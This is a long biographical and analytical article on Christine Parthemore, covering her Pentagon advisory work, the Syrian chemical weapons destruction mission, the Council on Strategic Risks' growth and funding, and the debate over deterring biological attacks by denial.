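# Christine Parthemore and the Council on Strategic Risks

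## Who is Christine Parthemore, and what did the Pentagon post involve?

Christine Parthemore is an American national security specialist who has worked on climate change, natural resources, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In January 2020 she became chief executive of the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR), a nonprofit security policy institute in Washington, founded in 2017, that studies large-scale risks and how they interact. Mallory Stewart, a former Assistant Secretary of State for arms control, succeeded her, reportedly on January 1, 2026. As of May 2026 Parthemore was still director of CSR's Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons, its institute for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Her authority on those weapons comes largely from an earlier job as senior adviser to the Pentagon official in charge of defending against them.

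### Career before CSR

Parthemore holds degrees from Ohio State University and Georgetown University, where she earned a master's in security studies. Her first widely noticed work was in journalism. According to World Politics Review's *Christine Parthemore*, she assisted the reporter Bob Woodward on two books, *The Secret Man*, about the Watergate source Deep Throat, and *State of Denial*, about the presidency of George W. Bush.

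She then joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, when it opened in 2007. Its co-founder Michèle Flournoy left in early 2009 to run policy at the Pentagon. The month she left, CNAS (2009) announced a program called "natural security", based on the idea that analysts should study energy, minerals, water, land and climate together as security problems. Parthemore later directed the program.

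At the end of this period, on September 21, 2011, Parthemore testified before the House subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific about rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and guidance systems. China then produced about 95 percent of the world's supply, and a year earlier it had halted exports during a territorial dispute with Japan. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *China's Monopoly on Rare Earths* (2011), Parthemore drew on history to argue that mineral crises tend to follow visible warning signs, such as political instability in a supplier country, thin stockpiles and rising demand. The most glaring sign, she said, is the concentration of supply in a few hands. She wanted the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department to include mineral disputes in their war games, and she favored better stockpiling, recycling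 and research on substitutes. She said domestic mining was "not a panacea" for every mineral but would help with rare earths.

Eight days later, the head of the natural security program posted a farewell, CNAS's *Hasta Luego* (2011), announcing a move the following week to the Pentagon, "the oddly-shaped building across the river". The post lists gaps in the field, including the spread of civilian nuclear power to new countries, which it calls a "game-changer for proliferation". Parthemore took up that subject after leaving the Pentagon. In 2016 she went to Tokyo on a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship to study Japan's approach to civil nuclear cooperation with other countries. She also founded a company, CLP Global.

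Alongside this work, Parthemore had been an adjunct professor in Johns Hopkins University's Global Security Studies program since 2010, teaching courses on energy and environmental security and on climate change and national security. The Center for Climate and Security reported in *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks* that she had taught hundreds of students, nearly all of them mid-career security professionals. The center is part of CSR, and Parthemore was a founding member of CSR's board.

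### The Pentagon office

Parthemore advised the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear, Chemical, and Biological Defense Programs. Vann (2021), later the acting assistant secretary, described the position to Congress as "senior advisor and technical expert" to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense. In Parthemore's time the office managed more than $3 billion a year for research, equipment, treaty compliance and partnerships with other countries. The Pentagon has since renamed the office and widened its policy role.

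Much of the money went to the Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which develops detectors, protective gear, vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for US forces. At a hearing on April 8, 2014, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2015 Budget Request for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (2014), the program's acquisition chief, Carmen Spencer, asked for $1.387 billion for the coming year. The request included $553.6 million for advanced development, $407.2 million for science and technology, and $320.5 million for procurement.

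The office also oversaw the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction program. Congress created Nunn-Lugar in 1991 to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals, and the program later expanded to other regions. Its Biological Threat Reduction Program helps partner countries secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks.

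The office's nuclear work involved the Nuclear Weapons Council, the joint body through which the Pentagon and the Energy Department coordinate work on the US stockpile. CSR's 2020 announcement credited the office with "directing" the council, which slightly overstates its role. The Assistant Secretary was the council's staff director and prepared its business, while a more senior official, the undersecretary for acquisition, chaired it.

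Parthemore also helped oversee the destruction of America's own chemical weapons, according to Lawfare's *Christine Parthemore*, a short biography that still gives her old CSR title. The United States had made more than 30,000 tons of chemical agent, and disposal was slow and expensive. Mauroni (2017), in *Eliminating Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, put the cost of the first 90 percent at just under $25 billion, with another $10 billion to $11 billion authorized for the rest. Part of the expense came from a long dispute over method. The Army preferred incineration, but environmental groups feared toxic emissions and pressed for neutralization, which breaks the agent down chemically in a liquid. Congress required neutralization at four of the nine disposal sites. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer, considers incineration cheaper and safe, and notes that neutralization leaves far more waste.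 The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023.

Andrew Weber was the Assistant Secretary from 2009 to October 2014. He had spent much of his career on threat reduction, and the Hertz Foundation's *Hon. Andy Weber* credits him with a leading part in operations that took bomb-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan and Georgia, and that bought up Moldova's MiG-29s, fighter jets able to carry nuclear weapons. He then moved to the State Department to work on the Ebola epidemic, and later became a CSR senior fellow and Parthemore's co-author. Going by these dates, both were at the Pentagon for about three years from October 2011. The farewell post does not name the office Parthemore was joining, so the exact day she started under Weber is uncertain, but her work on Syria, described below, falls within his tenure.

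A senior adviser in such an office has influence but little formal power. Even the Assistant Secretary's role is largely advisory in law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Ms. Deborah G. Rosenblum*, prepared for a later nominee, cites the statute under which the Assistant Secretary "shall advise" the Secretary of Defense. An adviser to that official can run projects, coordinate agencies and recommend how to spend money, but the Assistant Secretary and more senior officials sign the orders, and Congress sets the budget. Parthemore's biographies describe the $3 billion budget slightly differently, though neither says she decided how to spend it. CSR's announcement gives it as the office's budget, while the Belfer Center's *Christine L. Parthemore* says she "advised and assisted in managing" it.

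### What the two conventions ban

Two treaties govern this work. One, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, or weapons to deliver them. Research on vaccines and defenses remains legal, so whether a program breaks the treaty often depends on the state's purpose, and there is no inspectorate to check compliance.

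The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Members must also declare and destroy any they have, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check. The ban on transfer caused an unexpected problem in Syria because, read literally, it stopped other countries from taking Syria's weapons away to destroy them.

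### The Syrian mission

American planning began well before Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. In August 2012 the Assistant Secretary's office directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency to develop options for dealing with the stockpile, fearing that insurgents would get hold of it in the civil war. That winter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Offers to Help Neutralize Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter had Undersecretary Frank Kendall lead a senior group to find suitable technology. Hersman (2014), the Pentagon's policy official for countering such weapons, described parallel work with Iraq, Jordan, Turkey and Lebanon to reduce the danger to Syria's neighbors.

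The engineers came up with the Field Deployable Hydrolysis System, a portable neutralization plant whose core fit in two shipping containers. It mixed the agent with water and other chemicals to produce a low-level waste that industrial plants could handle. The Army had already used this process at Aberdeen, Maryland, to dispose of about 1,800 tons of mustard agent from the American stockpile. It demonstrated a prototype of the system in late June 2013.

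On August 21, 2013, Syrian forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from 300 to 1,400. President Obama threatened military strikes, and Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Syria's Chemical Weapons*. On September 27, the UN Security Council endorsed a US-Russian plan to eliminate the weapons by June 30, 2014.

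Weber later said preparation deserved much of the credit. *Pentagon Official Reviews Success in Counter-WMD Program* (Pellerin, 2014) reports that he told journalists American and Russian experts had met confidentially for a year before the attack, so the negotiators "had the plan off the shelf". He was describing his own office's success, but the June prototype supports his account, at least on the technology.

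The location was much less settled. An official quoted by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency recalled that "Plan A" was a plant just inside Syria, supplied from Jordan, which would have respected the treaty's ban on transfers. It proved politically unacceptable. The second plan was to use another country's territory. The Security Council provided the necessary exception to the treaty, but no government would agree to host the work. Albania, the last real hope, refused in November 2013. The Pentagon then put two of the hydrolysis systems aboard a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, to do the work in the Mediterranean.

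Syria had declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. Most were ingredients, because its forces mixed sarin shortly before use. The first consignment left the port of Latakia on January 7, 2014, and the last on June 23, after Syria missed a February deadline for removing everything. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected the chemicals under naval escort. In early July, the Danish ship transferred the most dangerous chemicals to the *Cape Ray* at Gioia Tauro, in Italy. Mauroni gives the following rough breakdown of the stockpile.

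| Place of destruction | Material | Metric tons |
|---|---|---|
| Aboard the *Cape Ray* | Sarin precursor (580) and mustard agent (20) | 600 |
| Finland | Other declared chemicals | 320 |
| United Kingdom | Other declared chemicals | 187 |
| Syria | Isopropyl alcohol, also used to make sarin | 130 |
| United States | Other declared chemicals | 60 |

The crew worked in 12-hour shifts while OPCW inspectors watched by video, and they finished in 42 days, on August 17 (Pellerin gives August 19). Neutralizing 600 tons of chemicals produced more than 6,000 tons of liquid waste. Plants in Finland and Germany burned this waste, although Congress had favored neutralization as an alternative to incineration. A company in Texas disposed of the final batch of industrial chemicals in early January 2016. By one estimate, the total cost was $400 million to $500 million.

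How much the mission achieved depends on whether Syria declared all its chemical weapons. Weber said in October 2014 that the strategic threat was gone, and pointed to Israel's decision to stop issuing gas masks to its citizens, but he allowed that Syria might have kept some small stocks. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in *Chemical Warfare*, judged that Syria had not declared its whole program, and cited OPCW findings of repeated chlorine attacks from 2014 onward. Some analysts suspect that the regime held back 10 to 15 percent of the stockpile. In April 2017 an attack with nerve agent in Idlib province killed more than 80 people, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW later held the Syrian government responsible. Mauroni, writing soon after that attack, still rejected the word "failure", because Syria had lost most of its capacity to make and use military-grade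 agents. That seems fair as a judgment on the tonnage, but the mission plainly did not end chemical warfare in Syria.

Parthemore's part is much harder to trace. Mauroni's account of the planning focuses on Carter, Kendall, the Assistant Secretary's office and the Army's engineers. The claim that she contributed comes from professional biographies, which their subjects usually supply or approve. The Belfer Center says she managed major projects in the Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, including "a multi-year effort contributing to" the Syrian mission. CSR describes the effort as "leading to" the mission. Both phrases fit the preparatory work of 2012 and 2013 better than the operation at sea, and neither identifies a particular decision, document or piece of equipment as hers.

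## How did the Council on Strategic Risks change under Parthemore?

When Parthemore became chief executive, CSR was a small organization that worked mostly on climate change. Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell, who already ran the Center for Climate and Security, founded CSR in 2017 as a parent body that could also study other large risks. Between 2019 and 2024, CSR's annual spending grew about ninefold. The largest funder of that growth paid for work on biological weapons and pandemics, which is much closer to Parthemore's field than to the founders'.

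### The organization in 2019

ProPublica's *Council On Strategic Risks*, which collects CSR's tax filings, lists Femia and Werrell as joint chief executives in 2018 and 2019. It lists Parthemore as treasurer in 2018 and as a director in 2019, when CSR paid her $39,865. The founders received $75,000 and $84,865.

CSR had three institutes. The largest, the Center for Climate and Security, studies how a changing climate affects armed forces and international stability. It spent $241,600 in 2018, or 77 percent of the three institutes' total, according to Impala's *The Council on Strategic Risks*, a profile based on tax data. In February 2019, Femia and Werrell launched the International Military Council on Climate and Security (IMCCS), a military network managed by the center. IMCCS says it was launched to meet demand from military professionals for a way to share information, and that its partners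 were research institutes in France and the Netherlands.

The weapons center spent only $19,700 in 2018. It was later named after Janne Nolan, an arms control scholar who sat on CSR's board. The remaining $52,100 went to the Converging Risks Lab, which studies problems that fall between the usual specialties. Parthemore managed the lab's one named project, which dealt with climate change, nuclear affairs and security together.

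At the January 2020 handover, the two founders became directors of research. The Center for Climate and Security announced that they would oversee research at all three institutes, including the Nolan Center, which Parthemore continued to direct. The founders now worked under Parthemore but supervised the research of her own center, which makes it difficult to credit any one person with what CSR published in the following years.

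### New programs

In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, CSR published proposals for the next administration. The main one was a White House strategy on "strategic security risks" that would bring together planning across government agencies. Parthemore spoke for CSR at the launch, but the proposals summarized research by many of its experts.

The next large step was in ecological security, the study of how damage to the living world, such as the loss of species and habitats, can threaten states. On February 9, 2021, the Converging Risks Lab published *The Security Threat That Binds Us* (Schoonover, Cavallo and Caltabiano, 2021), a report that called ecological disruption a major and underappreciated threat. The Center for Climate and Security's *Landmark Report from Security Experts Identifies Ecological Disruption* (2021) presented it as a call to "reboot" American national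 security institutions. Femia edited the report with Andrea Rezzonico of the lab. Despite her natural security work at CNAS, Parthemore neither wrote nor edited it.

Rod Schoonover, the lead author, was a scientist and had been a US government analyst for a decade. He became head of CSR's Ecological Security Program that August (Schoonover, 2021). In October CSR announced a major expansion of the program, with a grant of "close to $1 million" from the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation (Center for Climate and Security, *The Council on Strategic Risks Significantly Expands Its Ecological Security Program*, 2021). The program later moved out of the Converging Risks Lab. HSToday reported that Rezzonico was leading it from the Center for Climate and Security, where CSR had also hired a food security specialist and a forest ecologist. This evidence suggests that the ecological work was mainly done by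 Schoonover, Femia and Rezzonico, and that it grew while Parthemore led CSR.

Also in 2021, CSR chose Erin Sikorsky, then deputy director of the Center for Climate and Security, to direct the center. Security Magazine attributed the decision to CSR without naming who made it, but a chief executive would normally have at least approved the choice of someone to run the organization's oldest institute. The center's later work is better credited to Sikorsky than to Parthemore.

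Parthemore's influence is easier to see in the biological weapons program. CSR had held a workshop on the subject in 2019. In March 2020, two months after she took over, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $410,000 for CSR to recruit fellows and hold workshops on preventing the development of such weapons. A second grant followed in November, to expand the fellowship and start a new policy program. It began at $780,000, according to Good Ventures' *Council on Strategic Risks*, and later grew to $2.05 million. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.9 million over two years.

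Parthemore ran both CSR and the Nolan Center, which was responsible for work on biological weapons, so the fellowship is the change from these years most likely to have been her own project. That is an inference from her two jobs, because no one at CSR is named on the grant pages as the fellowship's originator.

According to the Milken Institute's biography, *Christine Parthemore*, she "helped launch" the Alliance to End Biological Threats. The wording implies that others launched it with her, but the biography does not describe what she did.

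CSR began working on artificial intelligence later, mostly through its Converging Risks Lab. The lab joined the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, in what MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship* calls the "AGI and National Security Convergence Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The project started from the premise that AI might advance faster than officials could prepare for it, and offered fellowships to people working on the problem.

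A separate fellowship, with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, took applications until September 2025. It paired AI specialists with nuclear weapons specialists for ten months of part-time research, after which each pair would publish a report. CSR also employs Kevin Cutright, a retired Army officer and philosopher who studies how generative AI affects judgment in national security. According to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, Cutright argues that these systems should mostly support human judgment rather than replace it.

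None of these descriptions mentions Parthemore, but she is indirectly linked to the AI programs through Yong-Bee Lim, who was a deputy director under her at the Nolan Center before becoming deputy director of the Converging Risks Lab. The programs are best described as the lab's work, started while she was chief executive.

### Growth in money and staff

CSR's tax filings show how quickly the organization grew. The figures for 2019 to 2023 come from ProPublica, and those for 2024 from Impala.

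| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.90 million | $0.59 million | $0.68 million |
| 2020 | $2.32 million | $1.20 million | $1.81 million |
| 2021 | $4.33 million | $2.18 million | $3.96 million |
| 2022 | $4.95 million | $3.32 million | $5.59 million |
| 2023 | $3.74 million | $5.27 million | $4.07 million |
| 2024 | $6.5 million | $5.4 million | $5.1 million |

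CSR's revenue in 2024 was about seven times the 2019 level. Most of the extra spending went on staff. In 2019 CSR paid four officers and directors a total of $207,604 and reported no other wages, though it may have used contractors. By 2023 it had 29 employees, according to Intellispect, and a wage bill of $3.4 million. Parthemore's pay rose from $120,000 in her first year as chief executive to $235,205 in 2023. Five colleagues earned between about $146,000 and $177,000 that year, including Sikorsky, Femia and Andrew Weber, her former superior at the Pentagon.

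CSR's $1.5 million loss in 2023 was probably less serious than it looks. American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year a funder promises it, then show a loss while they spend it. CSR had run surpluses in each of the previous three years, and returned to surplus in 2024.

A more serious weakness was that CSR could spend little of its money freely. At the end of 2023, donors had restricted $4.0 million of its $4.07 million in net assets to particular purposes or periods. The remaining $67,101 would have covered less than five days of spending at that year's rate. An organization in this position depends heavily on persuading its funders to renew their support.

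### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy lists six grants to CSR, all for biosecurity, worth about $12.4 million. The largest, $6.53 million over three years, also covers general operations, so CSR can use it more freely than a grant for a single project. Two smaller grants funded the fellowship. The six grants together equal more than half of the roughly $21.8 million that CSR took in from 2020 to 2024, although some of the money may belong to later years. According to Impala's summary, CSR does not get half or more of its revenue from a single funder, but these grants make that doubtful for at least some years.

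Grantable's *The Council on Strategic Risks*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation as CSR's largest funder. That ranking is wrong because the list omits Open Philanthropy, but the list is still useful for the smaller donors. It shows $825,000 from the Rasmussen foundation in three equal payments from 2021 to 2023, somewhat less than the "close to $1 million" that CSR announced. The Environmental Defense Fund gave $440,000 over five years. The Henry M. Jackson Foundation and a related endowment gave $250,000, much of it for the Center for Climate and Security.

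The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation supported CSR both before and during Parthemore's time as chief executive. The foundation lists three grants to CSR totaling $998,592. In 2018 it gave $380,000 for a working group on climate, nuclear and security affairs, and $18,592 to send CSR experts to The Hague to argue against nuclear-armed cruise missiles. In 2021 it gave $600,000 for work on American leadership in the safety and security of nuclear energy, as part of its withdrawal from nuclear security funding. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* names CSR among the organizations that shared the foundation's final round of nuclear grants.

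Together these grants suggest that CSR's funding shifted from climate toward biosecurity. In 2018 the weapons center accounted for 6 percent of program spending. After 2020, funders gave far more for biosecurity than the climate donors on Grantable's list gave for climate and ecological work. The climate center hired staff and took over the ecological program, but it no longer dominated CSR's finances as it had under the founders.

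### Is CSR nonpartisan?

CSR describes itself as nonpartisan, but its critics say its donors and positions lean left. One critic is the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits. On its website InfluenceWatch, *Center for Climate and Security (The Council on Strategic Risks)* calls the climate center an advocacy group with "a left-leaning position on global warming" and notes that several senior figures have held posts under Democratic presidents. The profile is careless in places. Its summary box still lists Femia and Werrell as chief executives beside 2021 financial figures, though elsewhere it correctly calls Werrell a former chief executive.

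The point about personnel is still accurate. Parthemore and Weber worked at the Pentagon under President Obama, and the board members Rose Gottemoeller and Daniel Poneman held senior posts in the same administration. One exception is Robert Kadlec, the health department's top official for emergency preparedness in the first Trump administration, whom CSR paid $106,000 in 2023 for advice on biosecurity. Retired generals and admirals have also served on the board.

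The donors lean left, in that they mostly support causes American liberals favor. Several work mainly on climate change or the environment. Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and large donor to Democratic campaigns, and his wife, Cari Tuna. CSR had no government grants in 2023 to offset this private money.

It is harder to establish whether donors' money shaped CSR's conclusions. A few grants supported a policy position as well as a topic. MacArthur wanted its travel grant to strengthen the case for eliminating nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and a family foundation gave $100,000 in 2021 and 2022 under the heading "Prevent nuclear weapons systems". But donors have good reason to fund organizations they already agree with, so these grants do not show that money changed anyone's mind. Donors more clearly influenced which subjects CSR worked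 on, because they restricted nearly all of its reserves.

Much of the disagreement is about what "nonpartisan" means. American law forbids charities like CSR to support or oppose candidates for office, and InfluenceWatch's complaint is about policy and personnel, not campaigning. CSR's description of itself is accurate in that narrow sense. Readers who take the word to mean politically balanced would be misled, especially about CSR's climate work, since the two main American parties are far apart on climate. Biosecurity has been less divisive, and Kadlec's advisory work suggests that CSR could find Republican partners there.

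### Mallory Stewart's succession

Parthemore's successor, Mallory Stewart, came from within CSR but had not been there long. Stewart is a lawyer who joined the State Department in 2002 and worked on arms control treaties. She became senior director for arms control at the National Security Council in January 2021, then served as Assistant Secretary of State from April 2022 to January 2025. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart* lists her next post as executive vice president of CSR. A profile by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, also titled *Mallory Stewart*, gives her current title as chief executive.

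If the reported handover date is right, Parthemore led CSR for almost exactly six years. Like Femia and Werrell in 2020, she gave up the top job but stayed at CSR, where she works at the Nolan Center. Stewart specializes in weapons of mass destruction, space law and emerging technology. Two climate specialists founded CSR, but its two most recent chief executives, Parthemore and Stewart, both have a background in weapons policy.

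## Can better defenses deter biological attacks?

Parthemore's main argument about biological weapons is that the United States can deter an attack by making it likely to fail. She and Andrew Weber made this case in September 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. They wanted the Pentagon to help make mass attacks "so ineffective as to be futile". Critics doubt that American defenses can become that good, and some doubt that many governments want such weapons.

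### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve the attacker's goals. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate. Mauroni, the former Army chemical officer who wrote about the Syrian mission, says in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19* (2021) that strategists developed both ideas for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. He notes that American presidents have mostly relied on punishment to deter biological attacks.

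Suppose a government values a successful attack at 100 points and counts preparing it as a loss of 20. Its expected payoff is the chance of success times 100, minus the 20, minus any expected penalty. If the penalty for being caught is also 100 points, a 50 percent chance of being caught is an expected penalty of 50.

| Illustration only | Chance of success | Expected penalty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
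| No deterrent | 60% | 0 | 40 |
| Strong denial | 10% | 0 | −10 |
| Punishment, 50% chance of being caught | 60% | 50 | −10 |
| Punishment, 20% chance of being caught | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate denial, 20% chance of being caught | 35% | 20 | −5 |

Punishment fails here when the attacker can probably hide. Denial still works because it does not depend on attribution (establishing who carried out an attack). But the numbers are the attacker's own estimates, so a good defense will not deter an attacker who underrates it. A leader about to lose a war might also value success at 1,000 points, which would make even a 10 percent chance worth taking.

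### The 2019 workshop

CSR was working on the idea before Parthemore became chief executive. In August 2019, it held a workshop with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, on whether technology and policy could make biological weapons obsolete. Experts from government, universities and industry took part under rules that kept their remarks anonymous. The workshop summary, *Making Bioweapons Obsolete* (Singh, Parthemore and Weber, 2019), gives the date as August 27 in one place and August 29 in another. It states that it represents neither a consensus nor CSR's official view, so it shows what the experts discussed rather than what Parthemore believed.

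The summary contrasts terrorists with rival states. Terrorists would want mass casualties, would use fairly simple methods, and would have little that the United States could threaten in return. A rival state would have military or strategic goals and better technology, and might prefer a smaller, stealthy attack that left Washington unsure how to respond. This difference complicates the later article's argument, which is mainly about attacks meant to cause mass damage. A defense that prevents mass casualties may do less against a state that isn't seeking them.

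Participants disagreed about whether a plausible defense would be enough to deter anyone. Some thought it might be, but others replied that attackers may not reason carefully, or may use biological weapons in desperation even if they don't expect them to work.

They were also divided over attribution. Some believed that a fast, effective response could deter attacks without it, because the attacker would gain so little. Others considered attribution critical, especially against states and their proxies, and a few thought the money might be better spent on threat reduction. The government had paid for factories to make medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests), but foreign companies had taken over several and others had closed.

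### The argument of 2021

By 2021 some analysts feared that the United States' mishandling of COVID-19 would give hostile governments a new interest in biological weapons. Parthemore and Weber agreed that the risk was real, but they thought the pandemic had also brought into use technology that could reduce it. They described a defense made up of linked steps.

Better defenses begin with early warning. Laboratories sequence the genetic material in samples from patients or wastewater, and machine learning and AI help them characterize a pathogen and track its behavior. Parthemore and Weber suggested constant monitoring on ships, at military bases and around major cities. They noted that Pentagon partnerships abroad had helped identify the first COVID-19 case outside China, and concluded that many parts of a global warning system already existed.

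Once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design a test for it. South Korea developed a COVID-19 test in two weeks. Military commanders could monitor troops who might be infected, give them known preventive drugs and keep them on base until doctors learned more.

Vaccines and treatments come next, and how fast they can be developed depends on platform technology, a common production method that manufacturers can adapt quickly to different diseases. The authors cite mRNA, which the Pentagon's research agency had supported for years. One COVID-19 vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month. By their account, discovery, testing and approval then took about 11 months, compared with the usual ten years or more.

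The final step in the argument is that a government has less reason to attack if it can see beforehand that the earlier steps would keep deaths and disruption low. The United States would therefore have to display its defenses as well as build them. Parthemore and Weber took as their model Able Response, a series of exercises that American and South Korean officials held between 2011 and 2015 to prepare for a North Korean biological attack. Parthemore and Weber wrote that one aim was to make North Korea question the value of attacking. Weber ran the Pentagon's biological defense office for most of that period, so he was well placed to know the aim, but he was not a neutral judge of the results.

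The authors expected the risk of retaliation to add to the disincentive created by denial, although they wanted to stop using nuclear weapons for this purpose. They also conceded that denial would be credible only if Americans and their leaders were united against biological threats. In October they repeated the proposal in a second article, *The US must separate nuclear deterrence from biological weapons* (Parthemore and Weber, 2021), asking the government to "formally adopt plans" for a denial strategy.

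### What it would cost

That April, CSR had proposed spending more on stronger defenses. Defense News' *After COVID, are billions in biodefense needed to deter adversaries* (2021) covered a CSR report, co-written by Parthemore, on the Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program. The program's budget had peaked at $2.2 billion in 2006 and had since fallen below $1.4 billion. CSR wanted at least $2 billion within a year, rising to between $6.5 billion and $7 billion a year, about three times the old peak. The money would fund gene-based treatments, portable detectors that could identify any pathogen, and annual drills.

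Parthemore told Defense News that these were "small dollars for big DoD", and $7 billion was less than 1 percent of expected defense spending. But the money would have had to come from other programs while the Pentagon was struggling to find savings. She wanted heavy investment over three to five years, so that the country could tell its adversaries, "you'll never be able to hit us this hard ever again".

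In their September article, Parthemore and Weber asked for much less. They said the strategy needed no significant new programs, only an end to recent cuts. Their main example was the Biological Threat Reduction Program, which the Pentagon's first budget under President Biden cut by nearly 45 percent, a few months after the White House had told the department to prioritize such work. Reversing cuts of this kind would not have brought the larger defense program close to $7 billion, so the two proposals leave it unclear how much a convincing defense would cost.

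CSR kept following the subject and published *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), an online guide to federal spending. The big increase does not seem to have come. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) describe the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense budget as largely flat for 20 years.

### Are the defenses good enough?

Mauroni replied to the September article two weeks later in the same magazine, *War on the Rocks*, quoting it without naming its authors. He thought denial "impossible to execute" against so many possible agents and hundreds of unprotected cities. Approved vaccines covered only two of the ten leading biological warfare agents. "Early warning" in practice meant learning of a release 24 to 48 hours later, in time to treat people but too late to prevent exposure. He also rejected two of the article's examples, Able Response and Operation Warp Speed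 (the government's crash program for COVID-19 vaccines), because he considered them efforts to limit casualties that had nothing to do with denial.

The disagreement on that last point is partly about words. A program that limits casualties can also discourage an attacker, even if its managers did not intend it to. Mauroni's point about coverage is harder to answer. Platform technology is meant to close the gap in coverage by letting manufacturers respond to an unfamiliar disease, but they can start only after someone has found the disease.

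The most detailed criticism comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, in a chapter of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024). She cites Parthemore and Weber's article directly. Credible denial, she argues, needs at least five things:

- surveillance that quickly detects and identifies a threat
- a public health system that can cope with a long emergency
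- a drug industry able to adapt its products fast
- good communication and coordination at every level of government
- the cooperation of the public

COVID-19 showed that the United States lacked strong biological defenses. Detection was slow, official advice kept changing, hospitals and health agencies were soon overwhelmed, and many people refused vaccines. The vaccine arrived in record time, but it drew on international research that other countries might not share after a deliberate attack. Parthemore saw the same faults in 2024, when bird flu spread among American dairy cows. Officials said manufacturers could make 125 million doses of vaccine within 130 days, enough to protect 62.5 million people at two doses each, or less than a fifth of the population.

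Parthemore and Weber had anticipated some of this. They blamed the failures of 2020 largely on politics and argued that poor execution should not hide what the technology could do. But an attacker would face the country's actual response, including its politics. By their own figure, more than 650,000 Americans had died in less than two years, despite the fastest vaccine program in history. Although eleven months is very quick for a new vaccine, it is a very long time for a country under attack to wait. The pandemic therefore supports their claim about the laboratory steps much better than their claim that an attack would achieve little.

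### Would an adversary be deterred?

North Korea is a hard case for the theory, because it was the intended audience for Able Response. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, October 2025) cites an April 2025 American government assessment that North Korea still has an offensive biological program. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where participants thought North Korea would probably use biological weapons over large areas of South Korea in a major war, to make up for its military weakness. Some of the 2019 participants had worried about a similarly desperate attacker. The Able Response exercises may have made North Korea more hesitant, but there is no public evidence either way.

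Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a denial strategy could even encourage states to acquire biological weapons. Claiming to be ready while defenses are weak may invite rivals to test them, and rivals may mistake biodefense research for weapons work, especially if the Pentagon runs it. Russia has spent years falsely claiming that American-funded laboratories in former Soviet states make biological weapons. Partnerships with these laboratories supply part of Parthemore and Weber's early warning system. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather give the work to a civilian body such as the health department. That might reduce suspicion, but it would weaken the military signal that Parthemore considered valuable.

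Her alternative is dissuasion, or convincing governments and terrorists that biological weapons are too difficult to be worth developing. In the invented example, dissuasion raises the cost of preparing an attack. Iraq worked on biological weapons for two decades and achieved little. The American program ran for 27 years, cost an estimated $700 million and produced only a small arsenal. She wants officials to publicize such failures. She also wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, since even imperfect ones would disrupt a secret program. She cites a 1999 memo in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept saying the weapons were easy to make.

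Some of her criticism does not apply to Parthemore and Weber, who do not claim that the weapons are easy to make and who also want to keep dangerous materials out of the wrong hands. Dissuasion also comes too late for a state that already has the weapons. A government could pursue both policies, though it would have trouble stressing in public both how frightening the weapons are and how rarely they work.

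Cross and Carus, who write about arms races in general and not about Parthemore, question the premise that interest in these weapons is likely to grow. Only about two dozen countries have had organized biological weapons programs since 1900, and no more than ten had them at once. Most programs employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. Cross and Carus attribute this restraint mainly to the weapons' lack of military value, and call a new arms race "highly unlikely". Parthemore and Weber feared that the COVID-19 pandemic would tempt adversaries, but Cross and Carus expect its uncontrollable spread to put them off.

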